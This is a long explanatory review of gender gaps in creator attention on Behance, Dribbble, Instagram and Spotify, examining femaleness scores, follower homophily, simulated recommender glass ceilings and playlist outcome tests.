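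Leaving out these controls would not isolate the platform's effect either, because the raw gap also reflects differences in supply, taste and networks. On supply, men and women in the sample had published similar numbers of projects, yet men's projects drew more views and comments. Men also followed more people, which may have gained them some followers in return.

Two omissions also affect the results. Kim's variables don't include when a user joined, and people who joined early have had longer to build an audience. The analysis also dropped 12,223 users, nearly a quarter of the sample, because the service could not confidently infer their gender. Many came from Asian countries such as China. Kim compared genders and countries in the same regression, so these users are missing from the country results too, even though comparing countries doesn't require knowing anyone's gender.

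### Scoring how typical a creator's behaviour is of women

Vásárhelyi and Vedres cleaned Kim's sample and kept the 30,186 users with at least ten traces of activity, of whom 28% were women. To balance the groups, they drew 6,000 women and 6,000 men at random and repeated the analysis on five such draws.

Vásárhelyi and Vedres first summarised what each user makes. They counted the user's projects in each of the 20 most popular creative fields, then applied principal component analysis, which finds fields that tend to occur together. This gave eight specialisations, including branding, fine arts, fashion photography, and web design with user experience (UX). Two senior designers named the specialisations, working separately, and agreed on the labels.

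Next, the researchers trained a random forest to predict each user's gender from their fields, their activity and the number of people they followed. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which sorts users by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has more than five branding projects. The forest combines their results into a probability that the user is a woman, which the researchers call "femaleness". It runs from 0 for the most male-typical behaviour to 1 for the most female-typical, and a man can have a high score.

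On Behance the forest had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.69, which means that if we picked one woman and one man at random, the woman would have the higher score 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Behaviour on Behance is therefore only weakly related to gender. Branding was the strongest sign that a user was a man, while fashion photography, web design and a high number of comments suggested a woman.

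The score first appeared in *Gendered behavior as a disadvantage in open source software development*, Vedres and Vasarhelyi's study of GitHub, where programmers share code. The newer version rightly leaves out the gender of a user's collaborators, because if men avoid working with women, a woman's lack of male collaborators reflects how others treat her rather than her own behaviour.

Comments should probably have been removed for the same reason, since in Kim's data they are the ones other people left on a user's projects. If the forest used that column, one of its main signs of female behaviour measures the audience's behaviour.

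The femaleness score also depends on how work is categorised. In Kim's count of topics in the same sample, fashion makes up 3.07% of men's projects and 1.90% of women's, yet fashion photography raises the femaleness score. These findings can both be true because a specialisation built from several fields differs from a single topic. But the score is not a simple list of things that women on Behance do and men do not.

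### Dividing the gap between gender and behaviour

Before any modelling, the middle half of men had between 41 and 928 followers, and the middle half of women between 25 and 401. For likes, the ranges were 66 to 2,264 for men and 47 to 980 for women. Vásárhelyi and Vedres also found that 45% of men and about 42% of women were still active a year later, a difference that could be due to chance.

They then fitted two models for each outcome. The first included gender and controlled for years since joining, activity and fields, and women did significantly worse on all three outcomes. The second added femaleness and let its effect differ between women and men. Femaleness had a significant negative association with every outcome, and the coefficient for being a woman was no longer significant.

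That last result applies only to women and men whose femaleness score is exactly zero, because those are the people the gender coefficient compares in a model of this kind. Few people are near that extreme. For a more typical comparison, the researchers took a man at the men's median score, 0.37, and a woman at the women's median, 0.63. The woman was predicted to have 26% fewer followers, 37% fewer likes and an 11% lower chance of staying active.

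The difference between the man and the woman can be divided in two steps. The first changes the man into a woman with the same score, and any difference in the predicted figure is due to gender itself. The second raises her score from 0.37 to 0.63, and the further difference is due to female-typical behaviour. The table sets the man's predicted figure at 100. The middle column is calculated from the percentages that Vásárhelyi and Vedres report.

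| Outcome | Man, score 0.37 | Woman, score 0.37 | Woman, score 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 100 | about 121 | 74 |
| Likes | 100 | about 109 | 63 |
| Staying active | 100 | about 96 | 89 |

On Behance, a woman who behaves like the typical man gets more followers and likes than he does. Female-typical behaviour reduces her followers and likes by more than the whole gap between women and men, and her advantage as a woman offsets only part of that loss. The study's headline figure, that behaviour accounts for 60% to 90% of women's disadvantage, combines a result for staying active on Behance (60%) with one from GitHub (90%) and doesn't describe followers or likes.

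The breakdown of the gap in staying active is the least reliable of the three. It attributes 40% of the gap to gender itself, but gender was not significantly associated with staying active on Behance in the fuller model.

On GitHub, where about 5% of active users with an inferred gender were women, the corresponding gaps were only 4%, 6% and 6%, so a larger share of women on a platform evidently doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

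Vásárhelyi and Vedres connect women's advantage in followers to a "visibility paradox", in which women in technical fields attract attention without gaining recognition as experts. The Behance results fit this only in part, because the researchers treat likes as a sign that people appreciate the quality of the work, and at the same score women also had an advantage in likes, though a smaller one. The researchers also warn that visibility can bring harassment, which the data do not measure.

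Separating gender from behaviour has a deeper problem, because the random forest calculates femaleness from fields and activity. The prediction raises femaleness from 0.37 to 0.63 while holding both constant, which could not happen for any designer. The activity variables also include views and likes, so they have the same problem as Kim's controls.

The two median scores are also further apart than an AUC of 0.69 would normally produce. This could happen if the forest scored some of the users it was trained on, because a forest can partly memorise its training labels. The score would then reflect gender itself as well as behaviour, and the division would attribute part of gender's effect to behaviour.

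### Testing the result with wrong labels

Since the gender labels are guesses, Vásárhelyi and Vedres tested the effect of more errors by swapping the recorded gender of 5%, 10% or 25% of users and rerunning the models. With 5% swapped, femaleness stayed significant in 70% to 87% of 100 reruns across the two platforms. With 10% swapped, it stayed significant in 81% to 90% of the reruns on Behance. With 25% swapped, it stayed significant less than half the time.

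This suggests that a modest number of random labeling mistakes probably doesn't undermine the result. The result also fades when the labels become poor, which suggests that the score is related to gender, since a score that predicted followers equally well with scrambled labels would have little to do with gender.

Tools that infer gender from names do worse with Asian names, so their errors cluster by country, and swapping labels at random can't reproduce that pattern. Vásárhelyi and Vedres's 2025 models also leave out country, although Kim had found a threefold difference between American and Indian creators. If specialisations differ by country, part of the country gap could appear in these models as a penalty on female-typical behaviour. The models do include joining date, which Kim's data lacked.

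### Is it discrimination?

Vásárhelyi and Vedres call their finding "behaviour-based discrimination". They use the term when audiences like many of the activities that women favour less than other activities. One such activity is not enough evidence, because a field like user-interface design might just happen to be unpopular. Corvinus University, where Vásárhelyi works, stresses in its account of the study that men who behave in ways typical of women are also at a disadvantage.

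One reply is that audiences may value some fields more. People might come to Behance looking for branding, and branding attracts men. *Expectation vs. reality*, a paper on online labour markets, similarly suggests that earlier results from Dribbble may reflect women selecting themselves into different skills and designs.

Every female-typical field could get fewer likes even if nobody thought less of a field because women work in it. Kim found that people overwhelmingly like work in their own fields. The topics of a user's own work and the topics of the work they liked had an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. In a community where seven in ten creators are men, the fields men prefer will have more people available to like them. It is uncertain how much this explains, since men's and women's rankings of topics were fairly similar.

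Nor does it help that men with female-typical profiles also lose attention. If a field is unpopular, everyone in it gets fewer likes.

Two features of the results support the word "discrimination". First, the models control for field, so a preference for branding over web design should not affect the femaleness coefficient. Second, men on Behance lost more than women as femaleness rose. If only the popularity of the work mattered, a man and a woman with the same profile should lose equally. The difference suggests that audiences react to the person as well as the work, although here the reaction goes against men. This evidence is weak, because two people can get the same femaleness score in different ways, one through fashion photography and the other through comments.

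Vásárhelyi and Vedres compare their finding with a lawsuit in which women accused Google of assigning them to lower-paid work because of their gender. Google paid $118 million. The comparison is strained because Google assigned its employees' work, while creators on Behance choose their own fields, even if training, clients and expectations influence their choice.

Viewers can also have preferences about features that have no obvious link to gender. In Kim's analysis of 542,345 project thumbnails, those with more white, grey or black got fewer likes from audiences of the same size. If women happened to use more grey, they would get fewer likes, but few people would call that discrimination.

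The data support only the narrower claim that creators with female-typical profiles got less attention, whatever their gender. To call this discrimination, one would want evidence that people value work less because they associate it with women. An experiment could test this by showing viewers the same project under different creators' names and field labels. A historical study could check whether a field's likes per project fall as more women enter it. Vásárhelyi and Vedres had a single snapshot and a follow-up on activity a year later, and they say they can't test causes with these data.

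### What Behance's own systems may have added

Vásárhelyi and Vedres acknowledge that they can't remove the effect of Behance's recommendations, whose workings are not public. They suspect that recommenders which match people with similar work and tastes keep specialisations apart. A visitor who looks at branding would see more branding and rarely come across the fields where women are more common.

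A recommender from the same year as Kim's sample shows in more detail how this could work. He, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Vista*, a project between the University of California San Diego and Adobe's research arm, trained a model on tens of millions of clicks and likes from Behance. For each viewer and project, the model adds up four matches:

- between the viewer and the project's creator
- between the viewer and the project itself, including how it looks
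- between the project's creator and the creator of the last project the viewer chose
- between the project and that last project

The first match captures loyalty to an artist even when the new work is in an unfamiliar style. The model learns a creator's position from what the creator has liked and who has liked the creator's earlier work. Knowing the artist or the look of the work helps most with new uploads, where it raised accuracy by up to 30%. Some of an artist's existing audience therefore carries over to each new project, while for a newcomer the model has only the images and a few likes to use. If men mostly like work by men, the model would also learn to place men close together, although it is not given anyone's gender.

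He and colleagues tested the model on stored data and did not compare women with men or one country with another. Their paper is evidence of what Adobe's researchers were trying in 2016, but Behance may have run a quite different system.

Soon afterwards, in June 2018, Adobe announced Behance's For You section in *How Creatives Create*. Adobe designed the section's recommendation engine to give more exposure to creators whose work had not yet been seen. If the engine worked as designed, it might have narrowed the gaps seen in Kim's data, since creators without followers would have gained the most. The announcement contains no results on the engine's effects, either overall or for women.

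No later study seems to have repeated Kim's comparison of countries with newer data. Adobe's *Information Pursuant to the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Behance had an average of 432,114 monthly active users in the European Union in the second half of 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how much exposure European creators get.

Recent work on recommenders in general indicates that the choice of ranking can greatly affect creators' exposure. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulates a network in which people both make and view content. When the simulated platform ranked content by popularity, more than two in three creators never had their work recommended. Showing the newest work first spread exposure fairly evenly. Recommending what similar users had chosen also did so, and it reached nearly every creator.

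Behance visitors can sort search results by most liked or most recent, and For You recommendations are based on each member's own views and likes. The gap between creators with large and small followings should therefore depend on how many visitors use each option, but those numbers are not in Behance's help pages.

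## Dribbble and Instagram: how follower networks affect reach

Kim's figures show that men on Behance have more followers than women, but not how the gap arose. Research on Dribbble and Instagram examines who follows whom and what happens when a platform starts suggesting accounts to follow. The Dribbble study observed the attention designers received, while most of the evidence on suggestions comes from simulations run on both real and invented networks.

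### Men's lead on Dribbble

For *Why Do Men Get More Attention?* (2017), Wachs, Hannák and colleagues collected data from Dribbble in autumn 2016, when designers needed an invitation from a member before they could upload work. The data cover all 994 teams on the site, the 6,215 designers who had posted as part of a team, and the teams' 60,406 images. They exclude designers who worked only on their own.

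The researchers inferred gender from American baby-name records and checked the portraits of people whose names were ambiguous or unlisted. They classified 4,654 people as men and 1,484 as women. Only 77 remained unclassified, whereas Kim lost nearly a quarter of the Behance sample.

For each designer, Wachs and colleagues averaged the views, likes and responses (comments) per image. A randomly chosen man had more views than a randomly chosen woman about 57% of the time, and more likes or responses about 54% of the time. But men's accounts were 24% older on average, and men had posted 60% more images. Men were also more likely to pay for a premium account (38% against 23% of women) and to describe themselves as a founder, director or other leader (19% against 10%).

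The regressions hold these differences and team size constant. The table gives the coefficient for being male, with an asterisk where chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Added to the basic controls | Views | Likes | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19* | 0.10* | 0.07* |
| Skills typical of men or of women | 0.14* | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| How "male" the designer's images are | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
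| Followers and Twitter links | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The outcomes are logarithms, so 0.19 means men got about 21% more views per image than women with the same basic characteristics. They also got about 11% more likes and 7% more responses.

### Skills and images

Wachs and colleagues identified gendered skills by comparing how often men and women listed each one, then shuffling the gender labels to see which differences could arise by chance. Of 150 skills, 38 were typical of men, including interfaces and iOS development, and 15 were typical of women, including calligraphy and copywriting. Designers who listed a female-typical skill got about 22% fewer views, whatever their gender.

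The paper concludes that women with male-typical skills do about as well as men. This overstates the result for views, where men still led by about 15% after the researchers controlled for skills.

The lead shrank further when the analysis included a maleness score for each image, similar to the femaleness score on Behance. A neural network turned each image into a list of numbers, and a simpler model used these and the image's tags to guess whether a man or a woman had made it. The combined model had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for tags alone and 0.62 for images alone, so the score depends more on how designers label their work than on how it looks. A rise of 0.1 in the score went with about 14% more views, and with the score included, being a man no longer made a significant difference.

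Wachs and colleagues scored each image with a model trained on other images, but they don't say whether they kept each designer's images entirely in either the training set or the test set. If a designer's images were in both, the model may have learned to recognise individual designers. Controlling for its score would then partly control for gender.

### What followers explain

Adding followers to the regression has the largest effect, raising the share of variation in views that it explains from 13% to 67% and nearly eliminating men's lead. This makes sense because Dribbble showed followers new work in a chronological feed, while everyone else had to find it, mostly through search.

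With the basic controls, men had about 23% more followers than women (a coefficient of 0.21), and 10% more followers went with about 7% more views (a coefficient of 0.72). Multiplying these coefficients gives 0.15, and adding the 0.04 that remains for being male gives the original gap of 0.19. Followers therefore account for about four-fifths of men's lead in views. The same calculation reproduces the gaps in likes and responses, where followers account for all of men's lead.

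But followers are partly a result of past attention, so controlling for them could hide bias in Dribbble's search, just as Kim's controls could hide bias on Behance.

Women got more likes per view. Wachs and colleagues suggest that women's closer networks made their audiences more responsive. Another possibility is that a small audience consists mostly of followers, who like work more readily than strangers do. The researchers describe their likes-per-view regression as controlling for follower count, but don't include follower count in their list of variables. They point out that a search engine that ranks by views favours men, while one that ranks by likes per view favours women.

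### Twitter as a stand-in for Dribbble

The follower counts came from Dribbble, but the researchers couldn't get its full list of who followed whom, so they used Twitter links between the same designers. They analysed 3,765 people with an exponential random graph model, which estimates how a pattern, such as returning a follow, changes the odds of a link, given the other links in the network.

In the fuller of the two models, a man's odds of following another man were about 63% higher than his odds of following a woman, if neither already followed him. Women were about equally likely to follow either. These figures combine several of the model's coefficients. Follows between two women were the most likely to be mutual, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that men often left other men's follows unreturned.

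Wachs and colleagues conclude that women had smaller, more tightly knit networks. The pattern of mutual follows is consistent with this conclusion, but the model showed no extra tendency for people of the same gender to form clusters of three or more.

Twitter is a weak substitute here. Designers' follower counts on the two sites had a correlation of 0.49, so one explains about a quarter of the variation in the other. Even identical counts wouldn't mean that the same people followed a designer on both sites. Three in ten designers had no linked Twitter account, and those who did may have used it to read news or keep up with friends. Twitter also suggested accounts to follow, so an algorithm may have produced some of the links that the model treats as designers' own choices.

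### A small network worked by hand

"People to follow" features often suggest friends of friends. In the invented network below, four men (Adam, Ben, Carl and Dev) and four women (Eva, Fay, Gia and Hana) each follow two people. Six of the men's eight follows go to men, while the women's are split evenly between men and women. To make a suggestion, the algorithm picks someone the member follows, then someone that person follows. It tries again if it lands on the member or on someone the member already follows.

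| Member | Follows | Possible suggestions | Chance of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Ben, Carl | Dev, Eva | 1/2 |
| Ben | Adam, Dev | Carl, Fay | 1/2 |
| Carl | Adam, Eva | Ben, Fay | 1/2 |
| Dev | Adam, Fay | Ben (by two routes), Carl, Eva | 1/4 |
| Eva | Adam, Fay | Ben (by two routes), Carl | 0 |
| Fay | Ben, Eva | Adam (by two routes), Dev | 0 |
| Gia | Adam, Eva | Ben, Carl, Fay | 1/3 |
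| Hana | Ben, Fay | Adam, Dev, Eva | 1/3 |

Women are half the members and receive 6 of the 16 follows, or 37.5%. The chances in the last column add up to 2.42, so women can expect about 30% of the eight suggestions. If everyone accepts the suggestions, women's share of all follows drops to 35%, and the next round starts from that lower share.

Women fare worse at two steps than at one because many routes pass through men, who mostly follow men. The network's small size exaggerates the drop. In a large network with the same following habits, women would get about 34% of the suggestions. If women favoured women as strongly as men favour men, women would get half.

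### Instagram before and after simulated suggestions

*Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* (2018), by Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau, examined Instagram data collected before the site began suggesting accounts. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, reports that the sample had about 550,000 users, 54% of them women. The study linked users by likes and comments rather than follows. Men were 1.2 times as likely to respond to men's photos as to women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to respond to women's photos as to men's.

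Among users with at least ten such links, women's share was 48%. The researchers then calculated whom two algorithms would suggest. One was a two-step walk like the one above. The other, Adamic-Adar, scores two people by the contacts they share, and gives less weight to contacts who are linked to everyone. Among users suggested at least ten times, women's share was 36% under Adamic-Adar and 30% under the walk. (Martineau words these figures as rates within each gender, but The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) describes the underlying chart as showing women's share at each level.)

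The drop from 48% probably overstates the algorithms' effect. According to Martineau, the top 0.1% of users had at least 320 links, but the matching thresholds for suggestions were apparently only 23 and 12. Users with ten suggestions were therefore a far more exclusive group than users with ten links, and women's share was already falling towards the top.

A fairer comparison would use the top 0.1% in each case. Women made up 26% of that group under Adamic-Adar and 28% under the walk. Martineau gives 54% for the original data, but this may be an error, since it is also women's share of the whole sample. The figure also conflicts with Stoica's *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks* (2023), where women's representation worsens as accounts become more popular.

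The likes and comments are observed, but the suggestions are simulated. No Instagram user saw the suggestions, so the data can't show how many people would have accepted them.

### When suggestions amplify a gap

Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau also built a mathematical model to explain the pattern. A network of red and blue members grows as follows:

1. A new member joins, and is red with a probability r of less than one half.
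2. The newcomer either picks an existing member at random or copies one of a random member's links, which favours people who already have many.
3. If the two have the same colour, they link. If not, they link with probability ρ, and otherwise the newcomer tries again.

In the version with recommendations, some links come from two-step walks instead, with the same rule for accepting them.

In both versions, the number of members with k links falls roughly as k to the power −β, so a larger β means fewer stars. The theorem ranks the values of β:

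red with recommendations > red without > 3 > blue without > blue with recommendations

As an invented example, suppose β is 3.2 for red members and 2.8 for blue ones. The share of a group with at least k links falls as k to the power 1 − β, so each tenfold rise in links cuts the red group's share 158-fold and the blue group's 63-fold. Red members therefore become 2.5 times scarcer relative to blue ones with each tenfold rise. If recommendations move the values to 3.4 and 2.6, red members become 6.3 times scarcer instead. The effect is called a glass ceiling because the gap widens as the number of links rises.

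In this model, amplification occurs only when one group is a minority, people who are already popular have an advantage, people tend to link to others like themselves (homophily), and suggestions follow existing links. Without homophily, colour would make no difference.

Instagram doesn't fit the basic theorem, because men were the minority there and still came out ahead. Stoica attributes this to unequal homophily, which can reverse the result. The Instagram data support this, since men favoured men more than women favoured women. But it also means that group sizes alone aren't enough to predict which group will gain. The model also leaves out the quality of the work. The Morning Paper reports that men's stronger homophily remained after the researchers controlled for how much people posted, but that control doesn't rule out a difference in photo quality.

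*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) seems at first to contradict the theorem. The researchers simulated 20 rounds of suggestions on versions of a network from Tuenti, a social site once popular in Spain, with users grouped by age instead of gender. A homophilic minority appeared in more than its share of suggestions, even when the majority was also homophilic. A minority that preferred the majority appeared in less than its share.

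The two studies define homophily differently. When both groups were homophilic, Fabbri and colleagues had each group keep 90% of its links within itself. A 30% minority then receives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of all links before any algorithm runs. In Stoica's model, both groups reject the same fraction of links to the other group. If that fraction is one half, and we ignore the advantage of already popular accounts, a 30% minority receives only about 26% of links. Suggestions can then enlarge the lead of whichever group already receives more links than its size would predict.

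Even when a group gains exposure, few of its members may benefit. In one of Fabbri and colleagues' networks, where a homophilic minority made up 10% of members, the best-connected 1% of that minority were getting more than three-quarters of its exposure after five rounds.

### Who reaches the top

In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) let the two groups differ in homophily from the start. They generated networks of 2,000 people, with minorities of 10% to 50%, and ranked everyone with two algorithms, PageRank and Who-to-Follow. PageRank scores people highly if other high scorers link to them. Twitter used Who-to-Follow to suggest accounts.

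In the model, the chance of following someone is proportional to that person's number of followers multiplied by a homophily value. If men's value is 0.8 for other men, it is 0.2 for women. When a man chooses whom to follow, a man with 10 followers then has a weight of 8 and a woman with 10 followers has a weight of 2, so she would need 40 followers to have the same chance of being followed.

The majority's homophily, its tendency to link to its own members, had the most influence on whether the minority reached the top of the ranking. In a statistical model of the PageRank results, it had an importance of 0.61, against 0.31 for the minority's homophily and 0.08 for the minority's size. When the majority favoured its own members more than the minority did, the minority was scarce at the top. When the majority preferred to link to the minority, the opposite happened. When people linked only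 by popularity, individuals' ranking scores were moderately unequal, and both groups were fairly represented at the top. Adding homophily made the scores more unequal and often put one group ahead.

Minorities that were scarce in the top 5% of the ranking were often still scarce in the top 80%, so showing 50 suggested designers instead of 10 might barely increase their share.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues also examined four real networks: physics citations, retweets, political blogs, and links between Wikipedia pages about American politicians. They compared women with men only in the Wikipedia network, where a mixture of popularity and homophily best explained the ranking. None of the four was a creative platform. The same mathematics could apply to designers from a small country on a mostly American site, but the researchers didn't test that.

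The researchers suggest that minorities can rise by making more links, or by favouring each other more strongly than the majority favours its own. On Dribbble, where about a quarter of the designers in the sample were women, this would leave women to fix the problem even though men's habits matter more. Favouring each other only moderately could even backfire. According to *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022), an earlier model penalised minorities most at moderate levels of homophily, the tendency to link to similar people, and they recovered only as homophily rose further.

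### Follow lists and feeds in 2025 and 2026

People also recommend accounts by hand. On Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, users can make "starter packs", lists of accounts that newcomers can follow together. Adleyba and Varol (2026), in *Who Belongs Together?*, cite an earlier study in which these packs produced up to 43% of a day's follows at their peak, and people on the lists gained followers. In their own sample of 2,718 packs, the demographic similarity between a pack's maker and the people listed varied by characteristic and topic. These observational results suggest that replacing an algorithm with human curators wouldn't reliably remove homophily.

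The way a feed ranks posts can make followers more valuable. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, one simulated feed reserved up to 60% of its places for followed accounts. Switching that feed from newest first to most popular first raised the Gini coefficient across creators by 0.36, to 0.73. The best-connected creators reached up to about 40 percentage points more of the users. Ranking by popularity across the whole site did not favour them in this way. The simulation does not model gender or homophily, but if men start with more followers, a feed that combines follows with popularity would add to their lead.

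A platform could instead suggest people from the other group. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) models a professional network whose members pass on job opportunities they can't use. Suggesting links between a privileged and an unprivileged group reduced inequality and, if the groups started far enough apart, also wasted fewer opportunities. Without such suggestions, inequality could grow even if nobody preferred their own group, because well-placed people gained more from linking to each other. This is a theoretical result about job opportunities, which people can pass on to others, unlike likes on a design site.

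Followers matter less where feeds mostly show work from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) notes that a TikTok post's reach is only loosely related to its creator's follower count. In *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025), male science communicators had greater reach and more views than female ones on YouTube, while the audience on TikTok was more evenly split. The comparison is observational, and the two sites also differ in their creators, viewers and video formats, so TikTok's feed may not explain the more even split.

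## Spotify: testing for bias against women artists

Followers largely determined how many people saw a designer's work on Dribbble, but a Spotify editor can bring a song a large audience even if the singer has few followers. In *Playlisting Favorites*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2018) estimate that a place on Today's Top Hits, one of Spotify's biggest playlists, adds about 20 million streams.

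Women get roughly a fifth of Spotify's streams, and researchers have tested in three ways whether its editors and algorithms are part of the reason. Two Spotify employees and a Harvard researcher compared the listening that Spotify recommends with the listening people start themselves. Economists checked whether songs by women did better or worse than expected from their playlist ranks. Other researchers outside Spotify set up accounts and recorded what it recommended. All of these studies examined the live service, unlike the simulations on Last.fm data. Only the team with Spotify employees could see which plays came from recommendations.

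### Recommended and organic listening

In *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020) examined 30 days of Spotify streams, starting in early April 2020 and counting only plays of at least 30 seconds. Recommended streams came from editorial and algorithmic playlists, while organic streams came from users' own searches and libraries. Women and mixed-gender groups together had 23.55% of recommended streams and 21.75% of organic streams.

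Bouyer and Cramer worked for Spotify, which benefits from a finding that its recommendations don't disadvantage women artists. Nobody outside the company can check the figures, because Spotify doesn't release the data behind them.

The gap of 1.8 percentage points could also arise because recommended and organic listening contain different mixes of genres. In the study, around 40% of pop performers were women or groups with at least one woman, while men alone accounted for 95% of rap and hip-hop streams. If organic listening were half pop and half rap, and women's share were 40% in pop and 5% in rap, their overall share would be 22.5%. If the recommender lowered those shares to 36% and 4%, but 65% of the plays it generated were pop, women's share of recommended plays would be 24.8%, higher than in organic listening despite being lower in each genre. Epps-Darling and colleagues acknowledge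 that pop may skew their results, but they report genre shares only for recommended and organic listening combined.

Organic listening is also an imperfect baseline. If someone discovers a song through a Spotify playlist, saves it and plays it from their library the next day, the second play counts as organic. Past recommendations therefore affect both figures and make them more alike. The study also counted streams, so it left out recommended songs that listeners skipped within 30 seconds. If listeners skip women's songs this early more often than men's, women's share of Spotify's recommendations was higher than 23.55%.

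A separate analysis of 200,000 paying American users over 28 days in September 2018 found that people who heard more women in recommendations also chose more women themselves. It didn't compare the share of women in recommendations with the share in users' own choices. Together with age, gender and favourite genre, the recommended shares explained about 37% of the variation in the share of women users chose themselves. The link with algorithmic recommendations was stronger for men than for women, and for people under 30 than for people over 45.

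The researchers describe this as predicting future organic listening, but both shares come from the same 28 days. The influence could run either way, since someone who often searches for women singers will probably get more of them recommended. Epps-Darling and colleagues say their results are not causal.

They also had data curators label the gender of 1,330 artists from six levels of popularity, each with ten times as many streams as the level below. Women, nonbinary artists and mixed groups were more common at the lowest level than in the middle. Solo women were more common again among the superstars, while mixed groups were scarcer. The researchers attribute the rise in solo women to a few stars and to genres such as pop and R&B. So women's share on Spotify doesn't fall steadily with popularity, contrary to what the glass-ceiling model of social networks would predict.

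The dip in the middle may mean that women find it harder to build on a small audience. But the lowest level probably contains many newcomers, so if more women have started releasing music recently, it would have more women even if women and men moved up at the same rate. The curators could not find information on at least 300 other artists, which makes the figures for obscure artists less certain.

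### Comparing similar songs

Aguiar and colleagues worked from public data. Using first names, they estimated that women made about a fifth of the songs by solo artists that entered Spotify between late 2015 and early 2018. They then looked at seven large playlists from May to December 2017 and tested whether songs by women were less likely to appear on them than songs by men that were similar in the artist's past streams, genre, tempo, key and several other features of the sound. They chose these controls by hand, then repeated the analysis using a machine-learning method to select them.

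They also defined "a song by women" in four ways. The strictest definition requires every listed artist to be a woman, and the loosest requires only that at least one of the first two be a woman. The shares below count songs whose first artist is a woman.

| Playlist | Women's share | Chance of inclusion, compared with similar songs by men |
|---|---|---|
| Today's Top Hits | 29.9% | higher under the two looser definitions |
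| Are & Be (R&B) | 23.1% | no clear difference |
| ¡Viva Latino! | 12.0% | higher under the loosest definition |
| Baila Reggaeton | 7.1% | no clear difference |
| Mint (dance) | 6.3% | no clear difference |
| RapCaviar | 6.1% | lower under three definitions |
| Rock This | 4.5% | lower under all four definitions |

A low share of women is therefore not enough to identify bias. Baila Reggaeton and RapCaviar had similar shares of women, but only RapCaviar included fewer women than the comparison predicts. Songs by women alone were about 1.2 percentage points less likely to make RapCaviar, a large effect given that only 2.5% of all the songs in the analysis made it. There is much less evidence on Rock This, because the analysis included only 25 of its songs, one of them by a woman.

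This method can't rule out the effects of differences that the researchers didn't record, such as a label's marketing budget. Controlling for past streams is also questionable, for the same reason as controlling for views on Behance. If earlier bias reduced women's streams, a woman with as many past streams as a man may be making stronger songs. An editor who picks her song for its quality will then seem to favour women.

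### How the outcome test works

The outcome test compares what a decision-maker expected with what happened, so it doesn't require a list of everything that makes a song deserve its place. For example, if a firm scores job applicants and the women it hires outperform men who had the same score, the firm scored the women too low.

For a playlist, a song's rank replaces the score, and its later streams replace job performance. The table gives hypothetical average streams for songs at three ranks, with two possible results for women.

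| Rank | Men's songs | Women's songs, result A | Women's songs, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120,000 | 140,000 | 92,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 120,000 | 72,000 |
| 6 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 52,000 |

In result A, women's songs in fifth place get as many streams as men's songs in fourth, despite having less exposure, so the editors had ranked them too low. In result B, women's songs in fifth place get 28,000 fewer streams than men's songs in fifth place. Moving up one place adds 20,000 streams, so the editors had given women a boost of 28,000 / 20,000 = 1.4 ranks.

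In a second paper, *Playlisting Favorites*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) also express the boost as a weight. The weight is the value an editor would have to place on a stream of a woman's song, relative to a stream of a man's, to choose the observed order. A weight of 1 would mean no bias. In result B, the editor ranks women's songs with 72,000 streams above men's songs with 80,000, so the weight must be at least 80,000 / 72,000 = 1.11. The editor also ranks men's songs with 120,000 streams above those women's songs, so the weight can't exceed 120,000 / 72,000 = 1.67.

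### Results for New Music Friday

The researchers applied the test to New Music Friday, a set of weekly playlists of new releases. In 2017, editors in each country ranked 50 songs a week, and each song kept its rank for seven days. On other playlists, songs move up and down for months, so it is unclear which rank reflects the editors' first judgement. The 2021 paper covers 14,747 top-20 entries in 26 countries from April to December 2017. Songs by women made up 21% of these entries.

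The test makes sense only if the editors were trying to put the most popular songs first, and they broadly were. More than 80% of the songs in first place reached their country's daily top 200, compared with about half of those in fifth place and a quarter of those in tenth. A higher rank also brings in listeners, but earlier work by two of the researchers found that this explains only about half of the pattern and that the rest comes from the editors' ability to predict hits.

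Women's songs got fewer streams than men's songs at the same rank, so the editors had ranked them higher than their streams justified. The boost was 1.40 ranks when the researchers measured success by the logarithm of streams, and 0.97 ranks by the chance of reaching the top 200. The corresponding weights were 1.17 and 1.08. When the 2021 paper compared similar songs instead, women's advantage was 0.76 ranks.

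The two methods show bias in the same direction for women, but the choice of method reverses the finding for independent labels. Comparing similar songs suggested that editors ranked independent music about one place too low, while the outcome test suggested that they ranked it two places too high.

The advantage for women also depends on which songs count as women's and which part of the playlist is examined. The table combines weights from the 2021 paper with results from the 2018 paper, which used a slightly larger sample. The last two columns show how many percentage points more or less likely women's songs were to reach the top 200 than men's songs at the same rank. A minus sign means the editors favoured women, and an asterisk marks results that chance is unlikely to explain.

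| A song counts as women's if | Weight | Ranks 1–20 | Ranks 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| every artist is a woman | 1.10–1.19 | −3.7* | −0.3 |
| every artist is a woman or a mixed group | 1.08–1.17 | −3.9* | −0.7 |
| the first artist is a woman | 1.01–1.09 | −1.6* | +1.9 |
| either of the first two artists is a woman | 1.00–1.03 | −0.1 | +2.9* |

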